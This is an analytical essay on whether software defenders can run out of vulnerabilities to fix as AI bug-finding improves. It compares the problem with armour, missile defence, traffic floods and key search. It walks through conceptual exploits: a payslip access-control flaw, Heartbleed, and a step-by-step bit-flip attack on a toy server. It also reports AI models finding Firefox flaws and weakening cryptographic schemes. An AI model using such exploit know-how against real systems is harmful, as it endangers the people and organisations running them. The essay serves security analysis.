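# Software Flaws Compared with Weapons and Armour: Can Defenders Run Out of Bugs to Fix?

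## The argument and its premises

Computer security borrows much of its vocabulary from war, including attackers and defenders, hardened targets, arsenals and arms races. This vocabulary leads people to expect that attack and defence will keep growing together, as guns and armour did. A steel plate stops a shell only up to a certain energy, so a navy that meets thicker plate can build a bigger gun, and its rival can respond with even thicker plate.

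Unlike armour, a program's defences fail only because of mistakes. Suppose that a program opens a file only for the file's owner, and that neither this check nor anything around it contains a mistake. The program will then refuse a stranger however many times they ask, even if a brilliant machine composes the request. If a program contains a limited number of mistakes, and each stays fixed once somebody has fixed it, then defenders could in principle leave attackers with nothing to use, even if the attackers' AI is far better at hacking than any person.

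Whether defenders can run out of bugs to fix became a practical question in 2026. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) judged that current AI systems, including open-source ones, are "getting really good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in software", and that this affects both attack and defence.

### The basic terms in one example

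A hypothetical company lets its staff read their payslips on a website, where the address of each payslip's page ends in the payslip's number. Under company rules, employees may open only their own payslips, and the payroll office may open anybody's. The programmer made the site check that a visitor has logged in, but forgot to make it check that the payslip belongs to that visitor. An employee can therefore read a colleague's salary by changing the last digit in the address bar.

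A *bug* is any mistake in a program that makes it behave other than intended. The payslip website may have dozens, perhaps including one that prints dates in the American order for the London office. Most bugs of that sort are only a nuisance. A *vulnerability*, or *flaw* for short, is a bug that lets someone do what the system's rules forbid, such as the missing ownership check. An *exploit* is the input or program that makes use of a flaw. Here, ten lines of code could request payslips 1 to 50,000 in turn and save whatever comes back. This exploit requires no force, because the website handles each request as programmed.

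The flaw is a *zero-day* while the website's maker does not know about the missing check, or has only just heard of it and has had no time to act. The maker fixes it with a *patch*, a change to the program that removes the vulnerability. Here the patch is a line or two of code that compares the payslip's owner with the person who has logged in, and refuses to show the payslip if the two differ and the person does not work in payroll. If the maker sells the same software to four hundred firms, each firm stays exposed until it installs the patch on its own machines. The flaw will probably also get a *CVE* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, so that customers can look up what they have to repair. Chauvin's *Vulnerabilities and exploits* gives the number of vulnerabilities published in 2025 as about 48,000.

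In *Machine Learning to Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (2019), Schneier gave a commercial reason why vendors ship such mistakes. Everyone would be better off if vendors found and fixed all bugs before release, but the market does not reward the delay and expense, so they release first and patch later. Schneier already thought that machine learning could change this trade-off for good, since reading code line by line is tedious work that suits computers.

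### Five premises

The claim that defenders can run out of flaws to fix, even against AI attackers, rests on five premises.

1. A remote attacker, meaning one who reaches a system only over a network, can enter only through a flaw.
2. A given program holds a finite number of flaws.
3. A repaired flaw is closed to attackers of any strength.
4. Defenders can find the flaws no later than attackers do.
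5. Repairs outpace the new flaws that arrive with new code, and they reach the machines that people use.

The conclusion is that defenders can end with nothing left to attack, however capable AI attackers become.

The premise that repairing a flaw closes it looks the safest of these, and it is where software differs most from steel. Once the payslip website checks that the visitor owns the payslip, a request for a colleague's payslip fails, whether it comes from an accountant or from an intelligence agency with a data centre. But the premise is partly true by definition. If the maker adds the check to the website and forgets the phone app that fetches the same payslips, the salaries are still exposed, and one would have to say that the patch did not remove the flaw. The difficulty then lies in finding every place where the mistake occurs.

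The premise that vulnerabilities are finite in number depends heavily on the word "given". *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) restricts the same claim to "any fixed system", and next month's version of a program is, strictly, a different system. The paper adds that attackers can use any vulnerability the defender has not identified and fixed, while the defender has to work to find them all. It uses these two points to explain a 2019 result by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe about the *offence-defence balance*, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. They argued that as both sides invest more, the balance can tilt first towards attack and later towards defence.

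A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Chauvin describes the attacker's arsenal as the vulnerabilities that the attacker has found and the defender has not. Say a program holds 100 flaws, and each side, searching independently, finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker then holds on average 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws that the defender has missed. That is just under five at p = 5%, 25 at p = 50%, just under five again at p = 95%, and zero at 100%, which Chauvin calls an "empty zero-day arsenal". The calculation assumes that the two sides are equally good and that nobody adds flaws in the meantime. Even then, better tools for both sides increase the danger until p reaches 50% and reduce it only after that.

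The AI researcher Richard Socher, in *AI Safety Paradox*, argues for the same conclusion from costs. He assumes that a system has a large but finite number N_d of "attack vectors", and that a defender with budget B_d who spends c on each vector can cover B_d / c of them. Socher expects c to fall as AI makes intelligence cheaper, until the defender can cover everything. This happens once c falls to B_d / N_d, which is above zero. With a budget of $10 million and 1,000 vectors, a defender can cover a tenth of them at $100,000 each and all of them at $10,000 each. Socher grants that an attack may cost less than the matching defence, but holds that this stops mattering once both are nearly free. He also says the reasoning fails if attackers can cut their costs massively and defenders cannot, or if the number of vectors is infinite. The formula leaves out time, so a defender who can afford every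 repair may still make some of them too late.

It therefore helps to separate claims about programs from claims about races to find and fix flaws. If attackers can enter only through flaws, the flaws are finite and repairs hold, defenders could eventually close every way in. They might still never do so, because attackers find flaws sooner or because programmers write new ones faster than anyone removes the old. The search for flaws may even bring back a *contest of quantity*, one whose outcome depends on how much each side brings, if the side that uses more computation always finds flaws first, as in the proof-of-work puzzles behind some cryptocurrencies.

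The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, makes two objections to the argument. The first is that some flaws are visible only to someone who knows what the software is for and who should be allowed to do what. On the payslip website, for example, a tireless reader of the code would see that any employee can open any payslip, but could not tell from the code alone that the company objects, since some firms do publish salaries internally. Saxe also denies that flaws are the only way in. Even a flawless website would not stop the worm Saxe imagines, a self-spreading program that talks people into handing over their passwords and card details and uses them to buy computing power for its next copies.

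### The argument before and after Mythos

Versions of the argument predate the AI systems that made it topical. *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All* (2025) observes that software runs on well-defined instructions, so people can in theory reason about its behaviour with great precision. It asks whether ever better tools could, in the limit, prevent all successful exploits. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a bolder claim in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). Replying to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superhuman AI wipes out humanity by 2030, he argued that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favours defence. A superintelligent bug finder that only attackers have would do great harm for a while, but he expected that once such tools are openly available, developers will run them on every change to their code and find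 the bugs before release.

Buterin made two exceptions. He expected bugs to survive where human intentions are themselves complicated, and in components that do not matter for security, where makers would rather use their gains to add features. He thought neither exception applies to whether an attacker can take full control of "the thing keeping us alive". That seems right for a rule as simple as "no outsider gets administrator rights", but much less clear for rules about which employee may see which record, which is where Saxe's objection applies. The evidence is also thin. It is largely a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, which an AI research tool compiled and which assumes top-quality security techniques. Buterin acknowledged being more optimistic than most very smart people in the field, but argued that if a hundred million superintelligent copies could not produce code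 without such flaws, superintelligence would be weaker than the scenario supposes.

*The zero-days are numbered*, an essay by Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, is the fullest recent statement of the argument. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published it in April 2026, after a search of Firefox with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The search led to fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in a single release.

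Holley admits that in the years before, the industry had "largely fought security to a draw", and that everyone quietly knew that getting exploits down to zero was unrealistic. Software makers instead tried to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford one, and even they would hesitate to waste it on a casual target. This strategy works like armour, since the defender can add thickness but a big enough gun will still get through.

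Holley calls security up to now "offensively-dominant" because the attack surface, all the places where an outsider's input can touch the program, is finite but too large to defend comprehensively with the older tools, and an attacker needs only one gap. Firefox has layers of protection, such as running each website in a sandbox, a separate process with few privileges. Attackers respond by combining a bug in the code that draws the page with a bug in the sandbox. Mozilla helped to build Rust, a programming language that rules out some very common classes of flaw, but it cannot halt all other work to rewrite decades of older C++ code. *Fuzzing*, feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures, works well in some parts of the browser and poorly in others. Elite researchers could find the remaining bugs by reasoning through the source code, but there are few such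 people and they work slowly.

The central step concerns the gap between bugs that machines could find and bugs that only skilled humans could find. This gap favoured attackers, because an attacker can put many months of expensive human effort into finding a single bug, while a defender has to look everywhere and cannot afford that effort for every part of the browser. According to Holley, Mythos Preview is "every bit as capable" as the best researchers, and the Firefox team has found no category or complexity of vulnerability that humans can find and the model cannot. If so, the gap closes, all discoveries become cheap, and months of effort give an attacker much less of an advantage than before. Discovery becomes cheap for attackers too, so the step works only because an attacker needs a flaw that the defender has missed, and a defender who can afford to look everywhere misses fewer.

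Holley concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will at last be able to find them all. This also assumes that stronger models will not keep finding kinds of flaws nobody has thought of. One reason to believe this is that the team saw no bug that an elite human could not have found. Another is that people designed Firefox in modules so that people could reason about it, though Holley concedes in a footnote that AI-written code may erode this property. The second reason is stronger, because the team's observation is weak evidence about models that surpass human researchers. A bug often looks findable once somebody has pointed it out, and a model that matches human researchers will find the bugs they could find.

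Holley also writes for an organisation that makes one browser and had staff who could drop other work for the task. A week later, Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, endorsed the conclusion on the condition that defenders can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly. One reader objected to the headline on the grounds that most of the vulnerabilities Mozilla described were not zero-days, a term some people reserve for flaws that attackers found first. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the dual use gap*, treats Mozilla's post as probably the best support for the optimistic view and raises the question of who gets defended. A frontier AI laboratory can hire incident responders and build its own monitoring, but a school, a hospital or the lone maintainer of a free software package mostly cannot.

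### How far to trust the comparison with armour

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a way to judge such comparisons in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). Her example was the physicists' picture of a gas as a crowd of tiny billiard balls. She called the features that balls and molecules share, such as moving and colliding, the positive analogy. Known differences, such as colour, which only the balls have, make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features not yet known to be shared or not, and these make a model useful in research because they suggest what to investigate next. Hesse also warned that a prediction from the model is unreliable if the feature that produces the effect in the model is missing from the thing being modelled.

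With both armour and software, opponents watch each other and adapt, and the defender has to cover a whole surface while the attacker chooses where to strike. As Holley puts it, attackers need only find "one chink in the armor". The most important difference is that a shell with enough energy will go through a plate, but no amount of force will get a request past a correct check. A shipyard also has to roll new plate for every ship, whereas a patch costs almost nothing to reproduce, though somebody still has to install it.

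By Hesse's safeguard, the history of guns and armour gives no good reason to expect either that stronger AI attackers must always get through or that defenders will win. Several features that would decide the matter are still in the neutral part of the analogy: whether the search for flaws rewards sheer spending as gunnery did, whether the supply of flaws runs low in programs that people keep changing, and how much of an attacker's work requires a flaw.

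## Contests decided by quantity: guns and armour, bandwidth, encryption keys

Guns and armour are the standard example of a contest of quantity. Let d be the amount of defence (inches of plate, say), a the amount of attack, and f(d) the smallest attack that gets through a defence of size d. In a contest of quantity, f(d) is finite for every d, so a large enough attack defeats any defence. It also grows without limit as d increases, so a large enough defence stops any attack. The attack succeeds when the ratio a / f(d) is at least 1. A correct check in a program does not fit this definition.

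How much the defender must add to stay ahead depends heavily on how fast f(d) rises. If f(d) rises in proportion to d, the defender has to match every increase by the attacker, but if it doubles with each unit of d, the defender can stay ahead with very small increases.

### Guns and armour, 1860 to 1900

The first seagoing ironclads, which appeared around 1860, had 4 to 5 inches of wrought iron over 36 inches of timber, according to Smith's *Introduction to the Development of Warship Armour*, which reprints a chapter of a 1937 US Navy gunnery manual. By 1876 it took about 22 inches of iron to stop a shell from the heaviest gun.

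Britain laid down the battleship HMS Inflexible in 1874 to answer two Italian battleships, and planned to give it four 60-ton guns. That October the designers switched to 81-ton guns with a 16-inch bore, and Italy responded by moving up to 100-ton guns before Inflexible was launched. Inflexible's waterline armour, 24 inches of iron, is still the thickest that any battleship has carried. It covered only a central block 110 feet long on a 320-foot ship, because a hull can carry only a limited weight of iron and stay afloat.

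The nineteenth-century formula named after Jacob de Marre gives the speed V at which a shell must strike to get through a plate:

V = K × D^0.75 × T^0.7 / W^0.5

Here T is the plate's thickness, D the shell's diameter, W its weight, and K a constant that depends on the quality of the plate. Since a shell's energy is proportional to W × V², squaring both sides shows that the energy needed to pierce the plate is proportional to T^1.4 for a shell of given diameter. Doubling the energy therefore multiplies the thickness a shell can pierce by 2^(1/1.4), or 1.64, so a shell that could just pierce 10 inches can now pierce 16.4. To pierce 20 inches, it needs 2^1.4, or 2.64, times the original energy.

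The exponent of T makes mechanical sense. If a shell pushed aside the metal in its path, the energy needed would rise in proportion to T. If it punched out a plug, the force would grow with T and would have to act over a distance that also grows with T, giving T². Real plates fall between these two cases. The formula also fits the history fairly well. HMS Warrior's main gun in 1861 was a 68-pounder with an 8.1-inch bore. The formula predicts that piercing Inflexible's 24 inches of iron with a shell from one of its own 16-inch guns takes about 29 times as much energy as piercing 4.5 inches with a shell from the 68-pounder. The weight of the shell rose from 68 to 1,684 pounds, so its energy rose about 25 times if the two guns fired at similar speeds.

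Kinetic energy predicts penetration less well for the hard-faced plates that came later. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, gives a formula for such plates in which the thickness pierced rises with the shell's velocity to the power 1.21, but with its weight only to the power 0.2. The hard face fails from the shock of the shell's front end, and the weight further back contributes little. With those exponents, doubling the energy by firing faster pierces about 52% more plate, while doubling it with a heavier shell of the same diameter pierces only about 15% more.

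Hard-faced plate was one of several improvements that let navies stop adding thickness. At a trial at Spezia in 1876, a 22-inch steel plate from the French firm Schneider outclassed all its iron competitors. By Smith's figures, 10 inches of steel, or of compound armour (a steel face on an iron back), resisted as well as 12.6 inches of iron, and nickel steel raised this to about 13. Then 13 inches of Harvey plate, whose face the makers hardened by baking it against charcoal for two to three weeks, did the work of 15.5 inches of nickel steel. Krupp's process of the 1890s brought those 13 inches down to 11.9. Multiplying these ratios together converts the armour of successive British battleships into iron:

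| Ship and year of entering service | Thickest waterline armour | Material | Rough equivalent in wrought iron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrior, 1861 | 4.5 in | Wrought iron | 4.5 in |
| Inflexible, 1881 | 24 in | Wrought iron | 24 in |
| Royal Sovereign, 1892 | 18 in | Compound | 23 in |
| Majestic, 1895 | 9 in | Harvey steel | 14 in |
| Canopus, 1899 | 6 in | Krupp steel | 10 in |

Other published equivalents rate the later plates higher and would put Canopus nearer 16 inches. Either way, protection at the waterline peaked around 1880 and then fell, as designers used the weight they had saved to cover more of the hull. Gun size peaked too. Inflexible's guns fired only once every 11 minutes when the ship bombarded Alexandria in 1882, and after a few guns of 110 tons, most navies went back to 12-inch guns with longer barrels and better powder. So even the textbook race was only partly about size.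 Each side reached a limit on what a ship could carry and then looked for a discovery that would improve its exchange rate, which means changing K in de Marre's formula.

### Missile defence and the cost of one more

The same question arises in missile defence, where the quantity compared is money. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. In a speech that the State Department's *Editorial Note* dates to 20 February 1985, his arms-control adviser Paul Nitze explained how such a shield would fit into American policy. Time reported his conditions that the shield survive a first strike and be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that new defences must cost less to add than new offensive weapons. If weapons were cheaper to add, Nitze said, each side would look for ways to overwhelm the other's defences and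 the arms race would get worse.

Nitze's rule compares costs "at the margin", so the size of the existing shield does not matter. Suppose it costs $30 million to stop one more warhead and $20 million to build one. The attacker can then cancel every $30 billion of extra defence with $20 billion of extra warheads. Costlow (2022) points out in *A Curious Criterion* that Nitze was setting a test for hypothetical systems while the programme was still exploring what was technically possible; nobody could yet put real numbers into the rule.

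President Trump ordered a successor, the "Golden Dome", in 2025. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system of roughly that kind would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, mostly for interceptors in orbit. *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) puts the fleet at 7,800 satellites, to engage 10 intercontinental missiles launched almost together. It needs so many because the satellites must strike in the three to five minutes while a missile's engines burn, and at any moment most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth.

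Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* puts the cost of this layer at $743 billion, with each satellite costing $22 million and lasting five years. The layer therefore costs about $74 billion per missile engaged. An attacker who adds ten missiles at the same launch site forces the defender to add roughly another 7,800 satellites. No intercontinental missile costs anything like $74 billion, so this layer fails Nitze's rule badly. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, note that North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 such missiles. They also stress countermeasures such as decoys, which make the ratio worse for the defender because a decoy costs far less than a warhead and may still draw an interceptor. The United States has spent over $500 billion on missile defence in seven decades, and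 Lamb and Grego say that no system has yet been shown to be able to stop even one warhead in the conditions of a nuclear attack.

The evidence on cost is more mixed for smaller weapons. Tugendhat, in *The Economics of Victory in Ukraine and Defeat in Iran*, complains that the United States fires $4 million Patriot interceptors at drones costing $20,000 to $50,000, so each interceptor costs 80 to 200 times as much as its target. But *Burn Rate*, a study of the June 2025 war with Iran by the American think tank JINSA, puts the cost of Iran's missile strikes at $1.1–6.6 billion and that of the interceptors at $1.48–1.58 billion. Iran's strikes may therefore have cost more than four times as much as the interceptors, or somewhat less than them.

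Such ratios also leave out the value of what the defence protects. Firing a $4 million interceptor at a $20,000 drone can be sensible if the drone is heading for a power station. Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* adds that air defences keep enemy bombers away altogether, a benefit that counting the interceptors fired does not measure. This is a fair objection to using the ratio to measure success in war, but a weaker objection to Nitze's point about whether an arms race would settle down.

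### Ways round the plate

Physical defences also fail through design mistakes, which an attacker exploits with an idea more than with a bigger gun. In May 1940 fewer than a hundred German soldiers landed gliders on the roof of Eben-Emael, a Belgian fort built to withstand heavy artillery, and put its main guns out of action. In the American Civil War, mines sank more of the Union's western river ironclads than enemy gunfire did. In 2025 Iran's underground missile bases held up well under bombing, but the strikes sealed the entrances and trapped launchers inside. Design mistakes can also destroy a ship outside combat, as in 1870, when HMS Captain, a British turret ship whose deck sat dangerously close to the water, capsized.

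A fort with an unguarded roof has something close to a software vulnerability, and the garrison can "patch" it by posting guards there. Unlike a software patch, though, a physical repair returns the defender to a contest of quantity. The attacker can go back to shelling the walls, and enough shells will still bring them down.

Offence and defence do not necessarily grow together. Scholars of international relations have studied the offence-defence balance for decades, mainly to find out when states have reason to attack one another. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. He concluded that this depends mainly on technology and geography, and that governments can misjudge it, as they did in 1914 when they expected quick offensives and got trench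 warfare. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998), defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. They thought that better mobility generally helps attackers and better firepower generally helps defenders, so a new weapon can raise or lower the ratio.

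Their definition assumes that both sides use their forces as well as possible, which is a strong assumption for generals and probably a stronger one for a company's IT department. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, cites the military rule of thumb that an invading army must be three times as large as the defending one, but says many people believe that attackers have the advantage in cyberattacks. Lohn doubts that a single balance for cyber conflict is worth defining, since "balance" can refer to money, damage, stability or inconvenience. Even the financial costs are hard to estimate. Earlier work that Lohn co-wrote found cost estimates for offensive cyber operations that differed by six orders of magnitude.

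### Flooding a service with traffic

Computing also has contests decided by quantity. The plainest is the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker has thousands of machines flood a website with traffic until real visitors cannot get through.

A shop might have a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second and customers who normally use 2. An attacker who controls 20,000 hijacked home devices, such as routers and cameras, can send it 400 gigabits a second if each device sends 20 megabits a second. The total traffic is then 402 gigabits a second. If the network equipment discards the excess at random, about 2.5% of the customers' traffic survives, and since a single page takes many packets, practically no pages load. To serve everyone, the shop would need a connection that carries 402 gigabits a second, about forty times its current capacity. In the terms of the definition,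 f(d) rises in proportion to d.

A flood of traffic can take a shop's website offline even if its software is perfect. This is consistent with the premise that a remote attacker can enter only through a flaw, because the attacker has not entered anything. But it limits what the argument can establish, since an attacker who wants to put a hospital's booking system out of action for a day does not have to get in.

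Both sides can get more bandwidth for their money. Attackers pay little because the owners of the hijacked devices pay for the bandwidth. They can also send short requests to badly configured servers with the victim's address forged as the sender, so that the replies go to the victim. If a 60-byte request draws a 3,000-byte reply, the victim receives fifty times what the attacker sent. Defenders can pool their capacity. If a thousand shops each pay a protection company for 1 gigabit a second, they share 1,000, which is enough to absorb the flood in the example as long as attackers do not target many of them at once. Repairs also help, since reconfiguring the servers removes the multiplier and securing home devices leaves attackers with fewer machines, but the remaining machines can still send a flood.

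### Guessing keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. With a good cipher and a randomly chosen key, an attacker who has only the scrambled message can do no better than try keys one by one. A key of n bits, each a 0 or a 1, has 2^n possible values, so each added bit doubles the number of keys the attacker may have to try.

A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. At 10^18 guesses a second, trying them all takes 3.4 × 10^20 seconds, which is about 10^13 years, or nearly 800 times the age of the universe. On average, the attacker finds the key halfway through. To finish the full search in a year, the attacker would have to double the guessing speed about 43 times, and the defender could cancel that gain by adding 43 bits to the key.

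A defender can use a longer encryption key with little extra work. AES, the most widely used cipher, scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key, so the longer key takes the defender 40% more work and multiplies the attacker's by 2^128. Key search is still a contest of quantity, because a finite number of guesses will find a key of any length, but defenders can win it by a larger margin than any navy ever had.

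Defenders can still lose by choosing too short a key. DES, the American standard cipher from 1977, had 56-bit keys, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found one in 56 hours with a machine that cost under $250,000. People's passwords are often weaker. Eight random lower-case letters give about 2 × 10^11 possibilities, fewer than a 38-bit key.

### When a discovery changes the price

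All these calculations assume that guessing is the best way to find a key. If somebody discovers a better method, breaking the same key can take far less work. Krupp's process similarly changed how much protection an inch of armour gave, though it helped the defender rather than the attacker.

RSA, a system in use since the 1970s, depends on factoring. Its public key contains a very large number, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can recover the primes can work out the private key. Trying possible factors one by one would be hopeless, but mathematicians have found much better methods. The labour for the best one known on ordinary computers, the general number field sieve, grows roughly as

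exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where N is the number to be factored. This grows far more slowly than 2^n. Around 900 bits, an extra bit adds about 3% to the attacker's labour, compared with 100% for a key that the attacker can only guess. RSA keys therefore have to be much longer than AES keys to be as safe.

The record for factoring one of the RSA numbers, which a security company published as public challenges, had stood at 829 bits since 2020 and was broken twice in September 2026. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition used the company's AI coding agent, Devin, to factor an 862-bit number on 3 September, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number on 19 September. By the formula, an 862-bit number takes about 2.6 times as much work to factor as an 829-bit one, and an 896-bit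 number about 6.7 times as much. Both records used a known method, without new mathematics. The method became cheaper to carry out because the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, and the two men ran it on machines that would otherwise have stood idle.

By the same formula, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, and Weis considers 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations that own large fleets of graphics processors. Some old systems still use keys of that length. The familiar remedy is for defenders to use longer keys, since factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about a billion times as much work as factoring a 1,024-bit one. But longer keys protect only what people encrypt from then on. An eavesdropper who recorded traffic under a weak key years ago can still read it once factoring that key becomes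 feasible.

A mathematical discovery weakened HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard meant to resist quantum computers, and it had come through two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, described an attack that Claude Mythos Preview had found with one researcher, in 60 hours and for about $100,000 in usage costs. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers count strength in bits, so for a scheme that should offer 128 bits, this cuts the steps needed to break it from 2^128 to 2^64. At 10^18 steps a second, breaking it would take 18 seconds instead of 10^13 years.

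HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so there was nothing to patch. In principle, the designers could have restored the security margin with larger keys, which would have made signatures bigger and slower, and to that extent HAWK was still in a contest of quantity. But its weakness also resembled a software vulnerability, because it was there from the start, experts had missed it, and whoever found it first would have had a large advantage. Defenders cannot rule out more such discoveries by using longer keys, because nobody has proved that the problems behind RSA or schemes like HAWK lack faster solutions.

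Most attackers don't try to break the encryption key, because the program that holds it is usually an easier target. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, which a large share of websites used for encryption. A programmer had left out a check on the length of a message, so anyone could make a server send back up to 64 kilobytes of its memory at a time. That memory sometimes included the private key, and a 4,096-bit key was as easy to steal this way as a 1,024-bit one.

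## What a logic flaw is, and whether a program holds a finite number

The term *logic flaw* describes a vulnerability as a gap between what a program's makers meant it to allow and what its instructions allow. For example, the makers of a server with the Heartbleed flaw meant it to return only what a visitor had sent, but its instructions also allowed it to send out its private key.

### No forced entry

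The idea that outsiders can get in only through such gaps is older than the debate about AI. In *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar*, a study for the US Air Force by the think tank RAND, the defence analyst Martin Libicki (2009) wrote that there is "no forced entry in cyberspace". Whoever gets in uses a path that the system provides. A system is supposed to do only what its designers and operators want, but it does exactly what its code and settings specify. Libicki wanted to stop military planners from applying ideas about force on land, at sea and in the air to cyberspace.

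Libicki's paths include more than programming mistakes. A thief with a stolen password comes in through a login page that works as designed, and an administrator can set the wrong permissions in a program that has no bugs. Libicki also treats floods of traffic as a partial exception to his rule, and notes that a strong signal on a radio link can overpower a weaker one and let false data in. His rule therefore supports the claim that a remote attacker needs some kind of opening, but it supports the narrower claim that the opening must be a flaw in the program only if one leaves out stolen passwords and bad settings.

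Libicki called it only a modest exaggeration to say that organisations are vulnerable to the extent they want to be. That seems too strong because, as he says himself, an administrator cannot fix a flaw in bought software if even the vendor does not know about it.

### An exploit as a program for an unintended machine

It is obvious how the flaw in the payslip website gives away a salary, but less obvious how a program that writes one number to the wrong place in memory can let a stranger take over the computer. The security researcher Thomas Dullien gives a general explanation in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*.

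A programmer has an intended machine in mind, with a set of states and rules for how inputs move it from one state to another. The program imitates this machine on a general-purpose computer. Some of the computer's states correspond to states of the intended machine, and others are brief steps between them. Dullien calls all the rest weird states. A bug can put the computer into a weird state. The program then keeps applying its usual rules to a situation they weren't designed for, so each further input changes the memory in unplanned ways. An attacker who works out what each input does can use inputs as instructions. Dullien calls the result a weird machine, and an exploit is a program for it that breaks one of the intended machine's security rules.

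Dullien's example is a tiny server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of numbers, each consisting of a password and a secret. It hands over a secret only to someone who sends the matching password. Passwords are 32 bits long, so a single guess at one has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance. In one version of the server, each entry takes up three neighbouring cells of memory, which hold the password, the secret and the address of the next entry. Dullien lets the attacker flip one bit of memory, once, at any moment. The attack goes like this:

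1. The attacker stores and removes pairs until one of the attacker's own entries sits directly in front of the victim's.
2. The attacker flips a bit so that the address leading to this entry is too high by one. The server now starts reading one cell late. It takes the attacker's secret for a password and the victim's password for an address.
3. The attacker sends that secret as a password. The server finds a match, returns a meaningless number and marks the three cells as free. In doing so it writes an address, the number 12, over the victim's password.
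4. The attacker sends 12 as a password and receives the victim's secret.

The server ran only instructions its programmer had written, in an order the program allows. A second version of the server keeps its pairs in a plain array and searches it from the start each time. Dullien proves that, if this version is secure to begin with, flipping a bit barely helps an attacker, because one who can't flip bits could get the same result with at most 10,000 extra messages. Even if each of those messages were a new password guess, the chance of success would be about 1 in 430,000.

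The attacker has the same power in both cases, and whether it is enough depends on how the programmer arranged the data, which is quite unlike a shell hitting armour plate. But Dullien does not think most programs resemble the safe version. He argues that complexity helps the attacker, because a more complicated program tends to give the weird machine more useful instructions, and that even experts often wrongly dismiss a bug as harmless.

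### What a patch closes, and why attackers chain flaws

Dullien thinks a single flaw probably allows infinitely many different exploits. A patch stops all of them because it keeps the program from entering the weird states from which they start. Schneier, quoted in Goldsmith's *Schneier on Hoarding v. Patching Vulnerabilities* (2014), says that fixing a vulnerability makes it unusable "even if the Chinese government already knows about it".

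In this sense, a patch either fixes a particular flaw completely or doesn't fix it at all, though Libicki warns that administrators can find a specific vulnerability but miss the broader design flaw behind it.

Some other defences only make attacks harder. Many programs put their data at random places in memory, so that an exploit which relies on a fixed address usually fails. If there are 65,536 equally likely places, and the program picks a new one after each crash, a blind attacker needs 65,536 attempts on average. Doubling the number of places doubles the number of attempts, so this is a contest of quantity, like guessing a key. Dullien doubts that adding more such measures will stop someone who attacks the same program repeatedly, because the attacker has to find a way round them only once.

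Layered defences force attackers to combine flaws, as with the browser sandbox that Holley describes. The security researcher Dan Geer (2019) notes that, in general, a good exploit may need more than one vulnerability. Suppose the code that draws web pages has ten flaws, the sandbox around it has four, and attackers can combine any flaw in one layer with any flaw in the other. They then have 40 possible chains. Fixing one sandbox flaw removes ten of them. Fixing all four removes every chain, even though the drawing code still has ten flaws. Defenders may therefore need to run out of bugs in only one layer, as long as every attack has to cross it.

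### The case for a finite number

A computer with n bits of memory can hold 2^n possible memory contents. The toy computer in Dullien's paper has 65,536 cells of 32 bits each, or 2,097,152 bits, so it has 2^2,097,152 possible contents, a number with about 631,000 digits. A fixed program also has a limited number of instructions, so the program and its machine together have a finite number of states, and only finitely many of these can break a security rule. If two flaws count as different only when they involve different sets of states, the number of flaws must also be finite.

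This limit is far too large to be useful, but the text of the program gives a much smaller one that does not depend on the size of the memory. If two mistakes count as separate flaws only when they are at different places in the code, a program of a million lines holds at most about a million flaws. Some flaws come from several places in combination, which raises the limit, but a finite text has only finitely many combinations. The missing check on the payslip website lets through an endless variety of forbidden requests, but it is a single flaw that one repair removes.

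### What counts as one flaw, and where a program ends

A common test for whether two failures come from the same flaw is whether one fix would remove both. Jonathan Spring (2023) points out in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that this doesn't settle the count, because someone still has to decide whether changes to several lines are one fix or two. If twelve pages of the payslip website lack the ownership check, a programmer could add it to each page or put it in a piece of code that all twelve use. The website has twelve flaws if we count the first way and one if we count the second. Either number is finite, but a claim like "we have fixed 90% of our flaws" means little without a rule for counting.

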